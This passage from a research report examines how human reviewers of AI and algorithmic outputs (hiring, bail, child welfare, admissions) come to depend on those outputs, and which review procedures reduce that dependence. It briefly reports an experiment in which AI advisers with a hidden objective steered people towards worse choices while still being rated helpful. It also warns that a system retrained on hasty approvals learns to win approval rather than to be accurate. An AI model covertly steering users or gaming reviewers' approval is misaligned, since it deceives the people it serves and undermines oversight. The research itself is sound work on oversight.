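People who used the agent made fewer serious mistakes. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the study, states that 55% of analyses without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those with it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. The comparison is weak, though. According to 新智元, the group without the agent was 11 people who had chosen to work that way, so 55% is six people. The 11 may also have differed from the other 50 in skill or motivation.

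Even if the benefit is real, it doesn't contradict the main result, because the agent could have prevented coding errors while also settling questions that have no single correct answer. A reviewer who checks only for errors would approve such an analysis, since neither option was an error. The hiring company's equivalent is a tool that reads every CV accurately but always values an unbroken career above a varied one.

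Expertise may help reviewers more with catching errors than with judging matters of preference. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who used an agent on a data-science test from a large American company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but finished less of it. In the Anthropic study, by contrast, IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. The tasks may explain the difference, because an expert can recognise an invalid solution but has less reason to object to a defensible choice.

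### Agreement because the output is right

Like a manager's acceptance rate, a reviewer's approval rate doesn't show whether the person copied the tool or agreed with it independently. A company needs some evidence of what its reviewers would have decided without the output or with a different one.

Schroeder and colleagues obtained that evidence from a control group. Everyone labelled the same excerpts, and GPT-4's suggestions were equally good whether or not anyone saw them, so their quality alone can't explain the rise from 40% to more than 80%. A control group shows that people's answers changed, but the company still needs an independent answer to find out whether they became more accurate.

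Randomly assigning the output, as in the Anthropic study, can show how far reviewers follow it even without a control group. The agent argued for each option about half the time, so any real advantage of one option over the other cancels out. The method is best suited to close decisions, because a company could hardly randomize whether its tool recommends a plainly unqualified applicant, except in a test case that affects nobody.

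In such a test case, researchers can make the output wrong on purpose. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options before and after they consulted an AI adviser. The researchers designed one option to be the best. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse one, and this moved preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Those advisers gave bad advice by design, so the quality of the advice can't explain the shift. More than three quarters of participants still called them helpful.

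Asking people for a judgment before and after they see the output also gives each person a baseline, as in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment. But people may defend an answer they have already given, so this method could understate how far they would follow an output they saw first.

### A rough figure for reviewer dependence

When there is a baseline, a simple calculation turns agreement into an approximate value for dependence. Let $A_0$ be the share of the tool's decisions that reviewers would have reached alone and $A$ the share they accept when they see them. If reviewers copy the tool in a random fraction $d$ of cases and judge the rest independently, then $A = A_0 + d(1-A_0)$, and so

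$$d = \frac{A-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

An approval rate of 90% implies a dependence of 0.5 if reviewers would have agreed 80% of the time anyway, but 0.8 if they would have agreed only half the time.

In the Anthropic study, the baseline is 50% because of the coin flips, so an agreement rate of 86% gives $0.36/0.5 = 0.72$. In the New York experiment, the rise from 40% to 81–87% for GPT-4's suggestions gives values between 0.68 and 0.78.

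The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the New York figures are for majorities of five, and majority votes magnify changes in individual choices. Suppose each annotator had a 45% chance of choosing any suggested theme when working alone, and a 70% chance after seeing the suggestion. The chance of a majority choosing it would then rise from about 41% to 84%. The formula would give 0.73 for the majority but 0.45 for each annotator. The true value for individuals is uncertain, since some themes were much easier to agree on than others.

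Both tasks also involved choices that reasonable people could make either way. Dependence is probably lower where a reviewer can check the answer, such as whether an applicant holds a driving licence, and it may vary with the reviewer, the screen and the time available. The linear illustration uses one fixed value for dependence across all these conditions, so the experiments can suggest a plausible range but not the right value for a particular company.

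The final gap depends on where reviewers' dependence falls between 0.45 and 0.72. If reviewers supply a fifth of the labels and the other assumptions are unchanged, the shortlisting tool would end with a gap of 8.3 points at the low end of that range and 9.0 at the high end, compared with 7.3 under blind review.

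## Review procedures that have been tested

The hiring company might make its reviewers less dependent on the tool by changing when they see its output, how much work a correction takes, who reviews or what help they get. Researchers have tested each kind of change, mostly by measuring single judgments, and several changes that sounded sensible made little difference.

### Judging before seeing the output

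Judging first is meant to keep reviewers from anchoring on the tool's score. The reviewer records a verdict on the application, then sees the score and may revise the verdict. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a family of techniques that make people think about a case before they accept a recommendation.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They received advice from an AI system that they believed to be 96% accurate. The researchers had edited the advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants classified each sound before seeing the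 recommendation and could then change their answer. The others saw the recommendation first.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and judging before seeing the AI's recommendation made no overall difference. In the last block, people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The AI was wrong about every recording in that block, so the two groups' final answers matched its wrong advice 48% and 35% of the time, respectively.

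Each group had only 24 people, so the difference is imprecise. A 95% interval for the effect of judging first, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from 27 points worse to 2 points better. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large benefit in that block but weak evidence of harm.

The accuracy of the answers people gave before seeing the recommendation did not decline significantly across the four blocks, and from the second block onwards it was higher than the accuracy of their final answers. So people often gave up a right answer after seeing the recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI, since their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the AI's declining reliability without being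 prompted.

If reviewers at the hiring company judge each application before seeing the tool's score, they produce two labels for it, a first verdict and a final one. The final verdict may repeat the tool's output, but the score for that application can't have anchored the first. The company could therefore use the final verdict to decide what happens to the applicant and the first to train the next version of the tool. But even the first verdict may reflect standards that the reviewer has learned from the tool over time, as participants in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment did.

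Other evidence favours cognitive forcing. According to *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), which evaluates an AI system for literature reviews, Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI, although people liked it less than low-effort interfaces. Cognitive forcing includes several techniques, so this result can't be credited to judging first alone. People who form an opinion first may also abandon it. In the face experiment, everyone answered first, but they still switched in a third of disagreements.

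### Blind review by a second person

Fully blind review requires a second person who sees neither the tool's score nor the first reviewer's verdict. The company pays for another complete judgment, and the applicant may wait longer for a decision.

A small comparison in Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), *Confirmation bias*, gives some idea of how well people do without seeing an AI's answer. The researchers paid freelancers to answer 48 difficult two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers could search the web for about 20 minutes per question. In the main experiment, 106 people also saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Ten others worked without AI.

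The unaided group averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but their scores varied much more. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Another two scored 50% and 58%, lower than 98% of those 106 people. The group was small, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, one would expect this wider spread if GPT-4's answers pulled everyone else towards the same score.

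Blind reviewers' mistakes are less likely to match the tool's, which makes their labels more useful for correcting it. A company that looked only at average accuracy would miss this benefit and might conclude that blind review had not helped.

### Several reviewers and an adjudicator

Two people can also judge each case separately and send their disagreements to a third, the adjudicator. Suppose each is right 73% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 39% of cases. If the adjudicator is equally skilled and also judges independently, overall accuracy is

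$$0.73^2 + 2(0.73)(0.27)(0.73) \approx 0.82.$$

This procedure takes an average of 2.4 judgments per case. If all three reviewers make the same mistakes, the adjudicator never receives a case and accuracy stays at 73%, so there is no gain.

Showing every reviewer the same output makes such shared mistakes more likely. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a very small feasibility study based on a submission to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Four people who read the same AI-written critique rated the submission 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings can't establish a general effect, and nobody knows the submission's correct score. But an adjudicator who stepped in only when ratings were far apart would have examined the original reviewers' ratings and not the second group's.

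At the hiring company, two reviewers who both consider a career gap disqualifying would never send an applicant with one to the adjudicator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases where people agreed with the system. The company could also audit cases where its reviewers agreed with each other, checking them against a work test.

### Effort and pay

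How much work a correction takes can affect whether people make one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to each check ten greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. When a figure was wrong, half the participants only had to mark it incorrect, while the others also had to enter the right value. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which contained a planted error.

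People who had to supply the right value made fewer corrections, leaving more errors in place but also changing fewer figures that were already right. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

In a feedback loop, a missed error and a needless change both add a wrong label to the training data, but only the missed error returns the tool's own output as a confirmed label. The extra work could therefore make reviewers more dependent on the tool while accuracy stays the same or even improves.

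The hiring company would create a similar imbalance if reviewers had to write a paragraph to overturn a rejection but could confirm one with a click. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement. That would make the effort more equal, but Beck and colleagues did not test it. It would also slow every review, and in the Anthropic study most analysts' explanations borrowed the agent's arguments.

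Bonuses made no consistent difference to accuracy. Beck and colleagues paid every participant £1.95 and offered half of them another £0.75 if they were among the most accurate tenth. Recchia and colleagues told half their participants about a possible £6 bonus, also without a significant effect on accuracy. Payments this small are little evidence of how salaries or careers would affect reviewers, but the results suggest that carelessness was not the main problem. The kind of error people missed suggests the same. Participants in the emissions study caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Training reviewers in the rules might help more with that last kind than a bonus would.

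### Choosing the reviewers

A week before the emissions task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical people missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also made more needless changes. Those who had not taken the survey performed much like the respondents who were more enthusiastic about AI, so a company that recruits reviewers without asking about their attitudes might get people who trust AI too readily. However, the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, and sceptics may differ in other ways, so persuading existing staff to distrust the tool might not have the same effect.

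Reviewers also vary in skill. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study by David Dobolyi and colleagues that compared nearly 4,000 people's judgments with those of six face-recognition systems. People who scored highest on a standard face-recognition test agreed most with the algorithms about which faces looked alike. Their judgments matched the AI's at least 15% more often, depending on the model, according to the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*

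The study measured agreement, so it doesn't show whether these people would also catch more of the algorithms' false matches. Dobolyi concludes that organisations should measure how good a person is at the task, as they would with a model. Noyes and Moreton (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face Identification*, likewise report that forensic examiners and professional teams had an advantage with masked faces.

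A skilled reviewer can still be biased. *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* reports three experiments with 5,798 people who reviewed AI decisions on financial support for locals and immigrants, and concludes that reviewers' politics compromised their oversight. The hiring company could test candidates for the reviewer's job on applications whose correct answers have been established independently, and check whether their errors fall more heavily on older applicants. This test requires reference data, which the company needs anyway to test the tool.

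### What reviewers are told

Labelling a recommendation as AI can change how people use it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise, a list of which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, the exercise had four correct answers and deserved an 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. For others, it had one correct answer and deserved a 2, so the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers also randomised whether the suggestion appeared to come from a colleague or an AI system.

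Their measure, the grading fairness gap, is the distance between the teacher's final grade and the fair one:

$$\text{gap}_i = \left|\,\text{teacher's grade}_i - \text{fair grade}_i\,\right|.$$

A teacher who leaves the 5 unchanged has a gap of 3, and one who corrects it fully has a gap of 0. Despite its name, the measure captures individual error and does not compare groups of students.

| Suggested grade | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" |
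|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair grade 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (fair grade 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

After adjustment for teachers' characteristics, the AI label widened the gap for harsh grades by 0.30 points, or 22%, which means teachers corrected less of the error when a harsh grade was labeled as AI. For lenient grades, the difference between the labels was not statistically significant. The gaps for lenient grades were larger under both labels, so teachers were less accurate with lenient suggestions overall.

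Goulas and colleagues attribute much of this to teachers' belief that a strict AI grader was competent. That explanation is tentative, because the teachers answered questions about competence after grading. The teachers also rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both scenarios.

If the pattern holds in hiring, reviewers would be slower to correct a score that was too low when it came from the tool than when it came from a colleague. Hiding the source of the score would be easy, but it may not help much. In the New York labelling experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people followed suggestions about as closely whether or not a note told them the suggestions came from AI.

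In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. They also gave AI predictions too little weight, partly because they overestimated their own accuracy, so a general warning to distrust the tool could make some decisions worse. The paper develops a method for choosing which cases to automate and when to show people the prediction. The managers' shared habits probably produce confident errors in the shortlisting tool, so automating the confident cases would leave many of those errors unreviewed.

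### Arguments and research guidelines

A company can help reviewers question the output instead of hiding it. Recchia and colleagues tested two forms of help in conditions that resembled real review, in that participants knew the model was usually but not always right.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both answers, then questioned the model freely. This group got 73% correct, compared with 69% for the rest, but the planned statistical test showed no benefit. Both groups scored below the 75% they would have got by always accepting the model's answer, which was right on three of the four questions.

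The two-sided arguments reduced the model's influence. Talking to the model made the odds that people gave its answer about three times as high if they had read both arguments, and about five times as high if they had not. An exploratory analysis also found that the arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. Corrections to the training data would be most valuable on those questions, so the procedure is worth testing in a trial designed to measure this effect. Reading the arguments takes time, however, and the stated confidence of people who read both matched their accuracy less closely.

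In the second study, 106 freelancers had 20 minutes of web research per question, and half of them also received research guidelines from GPT-4, such as a list of claims to check in its answer. Accuracy was 73% with the guidelines and 74% without them. In the first wave of participants, the guidelines made people slightly less accurate. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested lines of research likely to help, so the study tested mediocre guidelines.

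More checking did not reliably expose mistakes. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias may have led people to take support for any one claim in the answer as support for its conclusion. A reviewer in the hiring company who confirms that an applicant had a two-year career gap might similarly feel surer that the low score was right, although confirming the gap doesn't establish whether it should count.

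Participants in the study earned $17.50 per question. At that rate, one careful review of each of 500 cases would cost $8,750, before any bonuses or adjudication.

### Planted errors

A company can measure how well its reviewers work by adding known errors to the cases they check. Similarly, airport software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend planting errors in the output of AI agents and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining, but they do not report a trial of this procedure.

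To test reviewers with a planted error, the tester needs a reliable correct answer. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) is a protocol for testing AI judgment in science. The tester first establishes the correct answer independently and keeps a verified reference copy, then introduces one known change and compares the results with and without an explicit request to look for errors. A hiring company could test its reviewers the same way, for example by removing a required licence from an application while leaving the tool's high score in place.

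Planted errors also make it possible to estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. If reviewers find $k$ real errors and catch a share $c$ of the planted ones, the estimated total of real errors is

$$\hat N = \frac{k}{c}.$$

The estimate is only valid if real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, and the emissions study shows how far off it could be. Suppose reviewers find 24 real errors. If the company plants swapped digits and reviewers catch 82% of them, it will estimate about 29 real errors in all. But if spotting the real errors requires understanding the rules, and reviewers catch only 31% of those, the true total is about 77.

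Small tests are also imprecise. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true catch rate between 58% and 92%. A company can plant only the kinds of error it already knows about, so the test won't reveal a prejudice that nobody there has recognised. The company must also remove the planted cases before the next update, or it will train the tool on them.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may work towards the measure instead of the goal. They also suggest watching for reviews that become faster while the approval rate stays the same. That signal may be unreliable, because in the emissions study people spent about as long on the figures they judged wrongly as on those they judged correctly.

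### From reviewed cases to a retrained model

A procedure that improves reviewers' verdicts on the current system may not improve the system's next version. Mitchell and colleagues describe how the benefit could disappear if tired reviewers approve fluent summaries without much thought. If the developer then treats those approvals as success, training makes the system better at producing summaries that people approve quickly. The researchers recommend checking approvals against independent measures of review quality before using them for training.

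Recchia and colleagues tried to use good human checking to improve a model. They trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two best unaided participants had researched their answers, then had it produce similar research for 362 new questions. Its answers were no better than when they asked it the questions directly. They were trying to teach the model a research method, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a company retrained its tool on labels that reviewers had corrected.

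The table lists the evidence for each procedure and whether the study also measured a model after retraining.

| Procedure | Link of the loop it acts on | Best evidence here | Effect after retraining measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Reviewer's verdict, before it becomes a label | Schlicker and colleagues: no overall gain; 52% against 65% in the last block | No |
| Blind second review | Independent labels for training or testing | Recchia and colleagues: ten unaided people averaged 73%, with widely varying scores | Only for copied research methods; no gain |
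| Several reviewers with adjudication | Disagreements between labels | *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*: indirect; four ratings bunched together after a shared AI critique | No |
| Requiring the right value with each correction | Effort of changing a label | Beck and colleagues: more missed errors, fewer needless changes | No |
| Accuracy bonuses | Reviewer's motivation | Beck and colleagues: no effect | No |
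| Selecting reviewers | Source of the labels | Beck and colleagues: AI sceptics missed fewer errors | No |
| Hiding that a suggestion comes from AI | Reviewer's response to the output | Goulas and colleagues: the AI label widened the gap by 22% for harsh grades only | No |
| Arguments for both answers | Reviewer's response to the output | Recchia and colleagues: no overall gain; exploratory gain where the model was wrong | No |
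| AI-written research guidelines | Reviewer's search for evidence | Recchia and colleagues: no gain | No |
| Planted errors | Measurement of review quality | Beck and colleagues: people caught 31% to 82%, depending on the type of error | No |

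## Human review in hiring, courts, child welfare and admissions

Recruiters, judges, child-welfare staff and admissions officers already work with scoring systems they can override. Their everyday decisions are better evidence of how review works in practice than trials with paid volunteers, but they are harder to interpret because researchers rarely control who sees which recommendation. Overrides reduced the system's bias in some workplaces, but in others they brought back the habits the system was meant to replace.

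### Recruiters and a list of recommended candidates

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency, is the nearest real counterpart to the hypothetical company. Its recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people per vacancy. Since 2023, they have first seen a recommender system's list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) compared the gender balance of the results across 58,765 vacancies over 27 months.

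Their measure is the conditional demographic parity (CDP) ratio:

$$\text{CDP ratio} = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{woman},\, Q)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{man},\, Q)}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is 1 if the system recommends a candidate or a recruiter contacts them. $Q$ is the pool being compared, which here is every CV that recruiters could find that month. A ratio of 1 means women and men have the same chance, and a ratio of 0.7 means a woman's chance is 70% of a man's.

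Kaya and Bogers judged the system on its own by imagining that Jobindex automatically contacted the top candidates on each list, as many as the recruiters had contacted for that vacancy.

| Who chose the candidates | Average CDP ratio |
|---|---|
| System alone, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| System alone, vacancies where recruiters used the list | 0.710 |
| Recruiters, choosing from the list | 0.791 |
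| Recruiters who skipped the list and searched manually | 0.813 |
| Recruiters, in their own searches after using the list | 0.876 |
| Choices from the list and later searches combined | 0.854 |

The full list of 100 was even less balanced, at 0.642. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the system learned this bias from the years when recruiters could see candidates' names and photographs, which Jobindex now hides.

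Recruiters who used the list corrected part of its bias, raising the ratio from 0.710 to 0.791 in the same vacancies. Their later searches did better than searches by recruiters who had skipped the list, and it isn't clear why. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the list may have inspired the recruiters, or that they were aiming, perhaps unconsciously, for a more diverse shortlist. Balancing the shortlist deliberately would have been difficult, though, because they had to guess each candidate's gender from the rest of the CV. Recruiters may also have already contacted many of the men the list favoured, leaving more women among the suitable candidates they had yet to find.

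Differences between the vacancies may explain much of the difference. Recruiters decided case by case whether to use the list, often according to the industry and how difficult the job looked. Where they didn't use it, the system's own ratio was about 0.68, judging by the two averages in the table. The system was therefore already about 0.03 more balanced in the vacancies where recruiters used the list, which is equal to most of the 0.041 by which the combined approach beat manual search. (The paper's text gives this advantage as 0.063, but that figure covers only the later searches.) The evidence that using the list improved recruiters' selections is therefore weaker than the evidence that recruiters improved on the list.

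The recruiters' corrections were also incomplete. When Kaya and Bogers compared candidates only with others in the same job category, recruiters still favoured men in about 85% of the 87 categories. In childcare, where 64% of the CVs came from women, the ratio was 0.73.

Jobindex doesn't learn who gets hired, so the study can't show whether the recruiters' choices led to better hires. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites less encouraging evidence from Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that managers who often overrode a hiring system's recommendations made worse hires.

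### How often judges follow a risk score

In the United States, a judge who sets bail decides on what terms a defendant can go home before trial. Many judges see a risk score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, often with a recommendation attached. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research and conclude that such tools have had modest effects at most. In the first randomised field trial, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time but made errors about as often as they did without them. In that court, the recommendations alone would have been too harsh and wrong more often than the unaided judges, so overrides had errors to correct.

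Judges differ widely in how often they follow risk assessment recommendations. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. The judges' age, previous occupation and area helped predict how often they did so, but half the variation remained unexplained. *Judging Risk* reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

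A system's influence can fade, as it did in Kentucky. In 2011 the state required judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions and recommended that they not demand money from defendants with low or moderate scores. Full compliance would have raised the release rate for these defendants by 37 percentage points, according to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*. The rate rose by four points, from 63% to 67%, and the median judge overruled the recommendation about two thirds of the time. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, which draws on more than a million criminal cases, reports that even the early changes eroded as judges returned to their previous habits.

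Still, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) finds that the recommendation made judges 30–40% more likely to set bail without money for defendants near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Albright could separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score because Kentucky judges could already see the scores before 2011. Albright's explanation is that if a judge follows a recommendation and the defendant then commits a crime, whoever designed the recommendation takes part of the blame.

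The hiring managers in the running example might accept the tool's suggestions for the same reason. Their acceptances would then show which choice was safest for the manager, which would make them poor training labels.

### Race and other predictors of overrides

Albright found that judges in Kentucky overrode lenient recommendations in favour of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, which widened the racial gap in detention. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) summarise this work in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* Anwar and colleagues similarly found that racial disparities in detention were smaller when judges followed the recommendations more often. Judges who followed them at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed them at a low rate, with no difference in reoffending.

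Virginia uses risk scores in sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found that defendants' age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges there departed from the algorithm's advice. Judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the advice implied and were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. The scores' influence declined over time.

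Leniency towards the young isn't necessarily a mistake. A sentencing judge may think a 19-year-old deserves a lighter punishment even if the risk of another crime is high, and a risk score doesn't measure what anyone deserves. An override can therefore reflect a legitimate aim that the system leaves out or a prejudice that it was supposed to exclude, and the record of the decision may look the same in both cases. Bail decisions are easier to study because the law often limits judges to considering the risks that the score predicts.

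### The judges who beat the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied bail in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. To find out whether these overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same level of leniency:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{alg}}(R_j).$$

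Here $R_j$ is the share of defendants that judge $j$ releases, and $M_j$ is the share of those released who miss court or are arrested again. $M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$ is what that rate would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. A positive $\Delta_j$ means the judge's overrides did harm. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes of detained defendants from the results of more lenient judges, relying on the court's nearly random assignment of cases.

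The average $\Delta_j$ was 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, while 69% did worse than a rule that released the same share of defendants at random.

The more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the rest, and they had similar experience and politics. Only a background in law enforcement clearly predicted skill, and judges with that background were less likely to be in the more skilled group. The two groups used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way but differed in how they used other information, such as the details of the charge or the defendant's circumstances. Less skilled judges were harder on people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither is a strong sign of risk. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the less skilled gave more importance to demographic factors such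 as race, and the more skilled to mental health, drug use and financial resources.

Less skilled judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, their release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points on average. The rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly changed for white defendants. The more skilled judges showed no such reaction.

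After adjusting for defendants' likelihood of misconduct, the researchers found that only about a third of the judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. In this city, then, overrides improved the system's decisions for only a few judges and worsened them for most.

### Child-welfare workers and wrong scores

Staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Lee and colleagues describe two studies in which the staff's judgment improved on a risk score. In the 2020 study, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

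This is probably because the workers had other information. A hotline worker hears the caller's account and can ask questions, whereas a score calculated from existing records leaves out what the caller has just said. If a faulty calculation makes a dangerous household look safe, the score will conflict with what else the worker knows.

A miscalculated score is also an error that the workers don't share, which makes it easier to notice. The result is good evidence that experienced staff can catch a malfunction, but weaker evidence that they would object to a score that repeated their own assumptions about families.

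Cheng and colleagues' 2022 study is more relevant to bias. It examined decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were screened in for investigation. Unlike the overrides in Kentucky, the workers' overrides reduced the disparity, bringing the gap down to 9%. But a smaller gap doesn't show that the workers chose the right children. They could have narrowed it by investigating more white families unnecessarily, or by missing Black children who were in danger.

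### Admissions officers and two rival scores

Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a selective American university, where officers reviewed 19,545 applications alongside a 1-to-10 score for each applicant's predicted chance of admission. The researchers had trained one model on the previous year's admissions decisions and another on those of the previous two years. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For those applicants, the scores differed by about two points on average. The researchers randomly chose which of the two scores the officers saw.

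The experiment measured what Lee and colleagues call algorithmic sensitivity:

$$\text{AS} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_i(H_i) - Y_i(L_i)\big],$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if the university admits applicant $i$, and $H_i$ and $L_i$ are the higher and lower of that applicant's two scores. The average covers only applicants whose scores differ. If officers simply passed on the arbitrary difference between the models, AS would be well above zero.

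The university admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points is not statistically significant, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. But an increase of 1.1 points from 4.0% would raise an applicant's chance of admission by more than a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out heavy dependence on the score but not a modest influence.

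This contrasts with the strong influence of AI suggestions in the New York labelling experiment and the Anthropic study. Admissions officers had essays, recommendation letters and their own experience to rely on, and the university presented the score as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether officers mostly ignored the score or took it seriously but disregarded small differences in it.

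The result also does not show that officers would correct a bias common to both models. Both models learned from the same office's past decisions, so a long-held preference among the officers could raise or lower both scores together. Randomly swapping one score for the other would not reveal that bias.

### When overrides helped

In most of the successes, reviewers used information that the score did not include. Hotline workers had the caller's account, and the better bail judges used the defendant's circumstances. But most judges in the same city had the same reports and used them badly. Extra information helps only people who can tell which parts matter, and the survey suggests that some judges focused on the wrong parts.

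The authority to override did little by itself to improve decisions. The bail judges could override for any reason, and most of them made decisions worse by doing so, while the hotline workers sometimes needed permission and still resisted wrong scores. Public pressure didn't help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. They returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. A company that holds its reviewers answerable for every visible mistake might likewise make them more cautious without improving their judgment.

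How much time reviewers have may matter, but none of these studies varied it directly. At Jobindex, the candidates recruiters contacted were more balanced than those whose CVs they only opened, which Kaya and Bogers attribute to closer scrutiny. They also think busy periods, when recruiters have less time per vacancy, may explain some of the monthly swings in the ratio. The city's bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. The best of them beat the algorithm under those conditions, so a lack of time can't fully explain the others' results.

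Researchers could tell good overrides from bad ones because they later checked them against outcomes. Neither a judge's override rate nor years of experience would have identified the skilled judges. Judges mostly seem to lack this check against outcomes. When a released defendant commits a violent crime, the case usually goes to a different judge, who may then become stricter with other defendants. Judges would learn more from regular summaries of their own results than from an occasional shocking case. Jobindex's recruiters can see how many candidates reply favourably, but they rarely learn who got the job.

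### If the overrides had become training data

None of these studies tracked how overrides affected a later version of the system. Jobindex did not retrain its recommender during the 27 months, and the admissions models were complete before officers read the files. The mid-Atlantic city had updated its risk score several times, but the score predicts what defendants do after release, not what judges decide. The results still give some idea of what retraining on overrides would have done.

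At Jobindex, the recommender had learned from candidates' replies to recruiters' messages. Retraining it on newer replies would have added candidates that recruiters had found in their own searches and the system had left off its list. But about 71% of candidates never replied, so the new labels would have covered only a minority. If Jobindex had used recruiters' choices as labels and the system had reproduced their balance, its ratio would have moved from about 0.70 towards 0.85. That would have been an improvement, but the system would also have learned the recruiters' remaining preference for men.

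Any such gain would need to be compared with the change in a system that was not retrained. The recommender's ratio rose by about 0.002 a month without retraining, probably because the mix of CVs in the database changed. A company that retrained during those months might have credited its recruiters with progress that would have happened anyway.

Admissions officers' decisions depended little on the model's score, so training the model on those decisions would have fed little of its own output back to it. As in the linear illustration, the system would settle at the officers' own standard, including their biases.

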